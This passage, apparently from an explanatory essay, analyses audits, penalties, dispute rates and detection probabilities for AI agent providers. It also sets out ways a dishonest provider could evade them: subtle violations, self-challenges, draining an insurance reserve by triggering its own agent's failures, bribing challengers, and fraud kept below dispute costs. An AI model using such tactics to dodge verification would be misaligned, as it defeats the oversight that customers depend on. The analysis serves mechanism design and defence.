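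Random audits avoid the dilemma because the auditor earns a fee even if nothing is wrong. Yao and colleagues combine audits, which users fund through their fees, with voluntary challenges. If φ is the audit rate, φ_ch the challenge rate and ε₁ the share of fraud that a check misses, the chance of detection is

*d* = (φ + φ_ch)(1 − ε₁).

With 3% of claims audited, another 2% challenged and one fraud in 1,000 missed, *d* is just under 5%. Alves and colleagues propose lighter audits for EigenAI, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun a response. These verifiers can't impose a penalty, but a mismatch can lead to a formal challenge. In either scheme, an auditor could collect the fee and approve everything without checking it, so it would make sense to plant errors among the audited cases too.

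### How often people object

The best data on disputes come from UMA and the betting site Polymarket. According to UMA, 98% of proposed answers go undisputed. More than 80% of the disputes are over answers proposed too early, so about 0.4% of answers are challenged as inaccurate. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) finds an even lower rate in one part of the system in November 2025, with 64 disputes and 27,378 proposals.

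Errors seem rare as well. That month, 28 of 27,102 first proposals differed from the final result. But a false answer that nobody disputes becomes the final result, so it counts as correct. To estimate how many errors this comparison misses, someone would have to check a random sample of undisputed answers.

False claims about agents probably face less scrutiny than false answers on Polymarket, where traders lose money if a wrong answer stands and can usually check it against public news. Even there, few people file disputes. The 64 disputes came from 39 blockchain addresses, and one person can own several.

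### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the provider deliberately has its agent refund $480 to an accomplice. Let *G* be the gain, *S* the penalty and *q* the probability that the provider has to pay it. If the provider also has to return the gain in that case, cheating loses money on average when

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qS* < 0, or *q* > *G* / (*G* + *S*).

With a $480 gain and a $2,000 penalty, *q* has to exceed 0.19 to deter cheating. This threshold is also the checking rate in the equilibrium above, where cheating just breaks even. If the provider kept the $480 even after paying the penalty, the condition would be *q* > *G*/*S*, or 0.24. Alves and colleagues' paper contains both conditions.

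When detection is unlikely, the penalty has to be much larger than the gain:

| Probability of a penalty | Smallest penalty that deters a $480 fraud |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | $480 |
| 0.20 | $1,920 |
| 0.05 | $9,120 |
| 0.01 | $47,520 |

The bond limits what anyone can collect, so a nominal penalty of $47,520 deters a provider with a $2,000 bond no more than a $2,000 penalty would.

Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because being honest doesn't guarantee that a provider avoids a penalty. In Yao and colleagues' model, the penalty must exceed the saving from cheating divided by *d* − ε₂, where ε₂ is an honest provider's chance of being penalized. If cheating saves $1 and *d* is 5%, the penalty must exceed $20 when honest providers are never penalized, and $100 when they have a 4% chance of being penalized.

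A penalty that deters one fraud may not deter repeated fraud. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies systems that take only part of a provider's deposit for each detected fraud. Suppose a provider with a $1,000 deposit saves $2 a day by running a cheaper model. Each day it has a 1% chance of being audited and losing 20% of its current deposit. The expected penalty is $2 a day, so cheating breaks even. After the first penalty, the deposit falls to $800 and the expected penalty to $1.60 a day, but the provider still saves $2 a day, so cheating becomes profitable.

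Shang and colleagues estimate from price differences between models that cheating could add 1.5% to 8% to a provider's earnings in three existing systems, including EigenAI and VeriLLM. Taking a provider's whole deposit after the first detected fraud would remove the incentive to cheat, but an honest provider could then lose its deposit to a single wrongful verdict. Requiring providers to refill their deposits before taking more work should also help deter cheating.

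### A chain of probabilities

For a provider to pay a penalty, several things have to go right in a row. The numbers here are invented:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| The trace records the violation accurately | 0.95 |
| A written rule catches it | 0.80 |
| Somebody challenges it | 0.50 |
| The adjudicator upholds the challenge | 0.95 |
| All four | 0.36 |

With a 0.36 probability of being penalized, the $2,000 penalty deters the $480 fraud. If people challenge only 20% of violations, that probability drops to 0.14 and deterrence fails. Restoring it would require a penalty of more than $2,800 or a challenge rate of at least 27%. Deterrence would also fail if the rules caught only 18% of violations, as Hua and colleagues' did on customer-service tasks with the original harness, because the probability would be 0.08.

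The third number in the chain is the share of false claims that somebody challenges. UMA's dispute rates can't be used for it because they measure disputes as a share of all claims.

Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one applies to the cases that passed the earlier links. Averages measured separately can mislead, because some violations are harder to catch at every stage. Suppose half of all violations are blatant and half are subtle, with the first and last links still at 0.95:

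| | Rule catches it | Somebody challenges it | All four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant violations | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Subtle violations | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The two averages are the same as before, but the overall probability is 0.42 instead of 0.36. The increase may not protect the shop, because a dishonest provider can choose which violations to commit. If it commits only subtle ones, it faces a 6% risk, far below the 19% needed. The provider also writes the harness and may run the complaints channel, so it can weaken several links at once.

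### Colluding and draining the reserve

A provider can challenge itself under another name. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's example, someone with a deposit of 10 ETH (Ethereum's currency) submits a false answer, challenges it and collects an expected jackpot of 1,000 ETH. Truebit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot.

Self-challenges also weaken ordinary penalties, because a provider that fears detection can have an accomplice challenge it first and win the bond back. Truebit pays successful challengers at most half of the loser's deposit, and Mamageishvili and Felten also assume that a real system would burn part of it, so that nobody receives that part. If half of a $2,000 bond is burned, a self-challenge costs the provider $1,000, and *q* has to exceed 0.32 instead of 0.19. Burning more would deter more cheating but leave less for honest challengers.

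Hua and colleagues describe a related attack on their own insurance scheme. A provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise can trigger the failure in its own sessions and claim the payouts. Each session allows only one payout per promise, but ten sessions with $500 payouts would empty a $5,000 reserve. Real customers who filed later would have to wait for new money. They can check the reserve before a session starts, but the provider can still drain it before they file. Because everyone can see the empty reserve on the blockchain, Hua and colleagues expect a provider to get away with this only once before its reputation suffers.

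A provider can also pay a challenger to keep quiet. If the challenger would win $1,000 and the provider would lose $2,000, any payment between those amounts benefits both. This gets expensive when anyone can object, because the provider has to pay everyone who might notice. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) points out that optimistic systems need only one honest challenger, however many others collude. When the trace is private, though, the shop owner may be the only person who could challenge the refund.

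### When a rerun costs more than the prize

Some false claims go unchallenged because exposing them costs too much. Yao and colleagues require the challenger's share of the penalty to exceed the cost of rerunning the model and completing the dispute. But this condition assumes the challenger already knows that a response is false. If one response in 1,000 is false and a rerun costs five cents, finding a false one costs $50 on average, not including the cost of the dispute.

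Challengers also need the weights and suitable GPUs, a fixed cost that a small shop could hardly justify for one refund. Blockchain fees can add more. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume for the Base network, a disputed claim costs $309 from registering the contract to the ruling.

A provider that knows these costs can cheat in small amounts. Ten wrongful charges of $48 bring in as much as one of $480, but no $48 charge is worth a $309 dispute. Customers could combine many small claims into one case or share the cost of a professional watcher. They can also save the rerun for cases where they have already found something odd through a cheaper check of the trace.

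### Penalties and honest mistakes

Deterrence works on a provider that weighs the gain from cheating against the penalty. A model misreading an order or a bug in the harness is not a deliberate choice, and a larger bond won't reduce the model's misreadings.

A penalty can still give the provider a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose its agent issues 20 wrongful $480 refunds a month, and each successful challenge costs the provider $2,480 in compensation and penalty. At the chain's 0.36 probability of a successful challenge, the expected cost is about $17,900 a month, so a fix that prevents half of the mistakes is worth up to $8,950 a month. At a probability of 0.14, the same fix is worth only about $3,600 a month. If the fix costs $5,000 a month, the provider will buy it in the first case and keep paying penalties in the second.

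No amount of money will prevent every mistake. Hua and colleagues' scheme pays customers for accidental violations as well as deliberate ones, so for honest providers it works more like insurance than punishment. But it pays only customers who notice and object. Even if the probability of that were 0.36, about 13 of the 20 wrongful refunds each month would go uncompensated.
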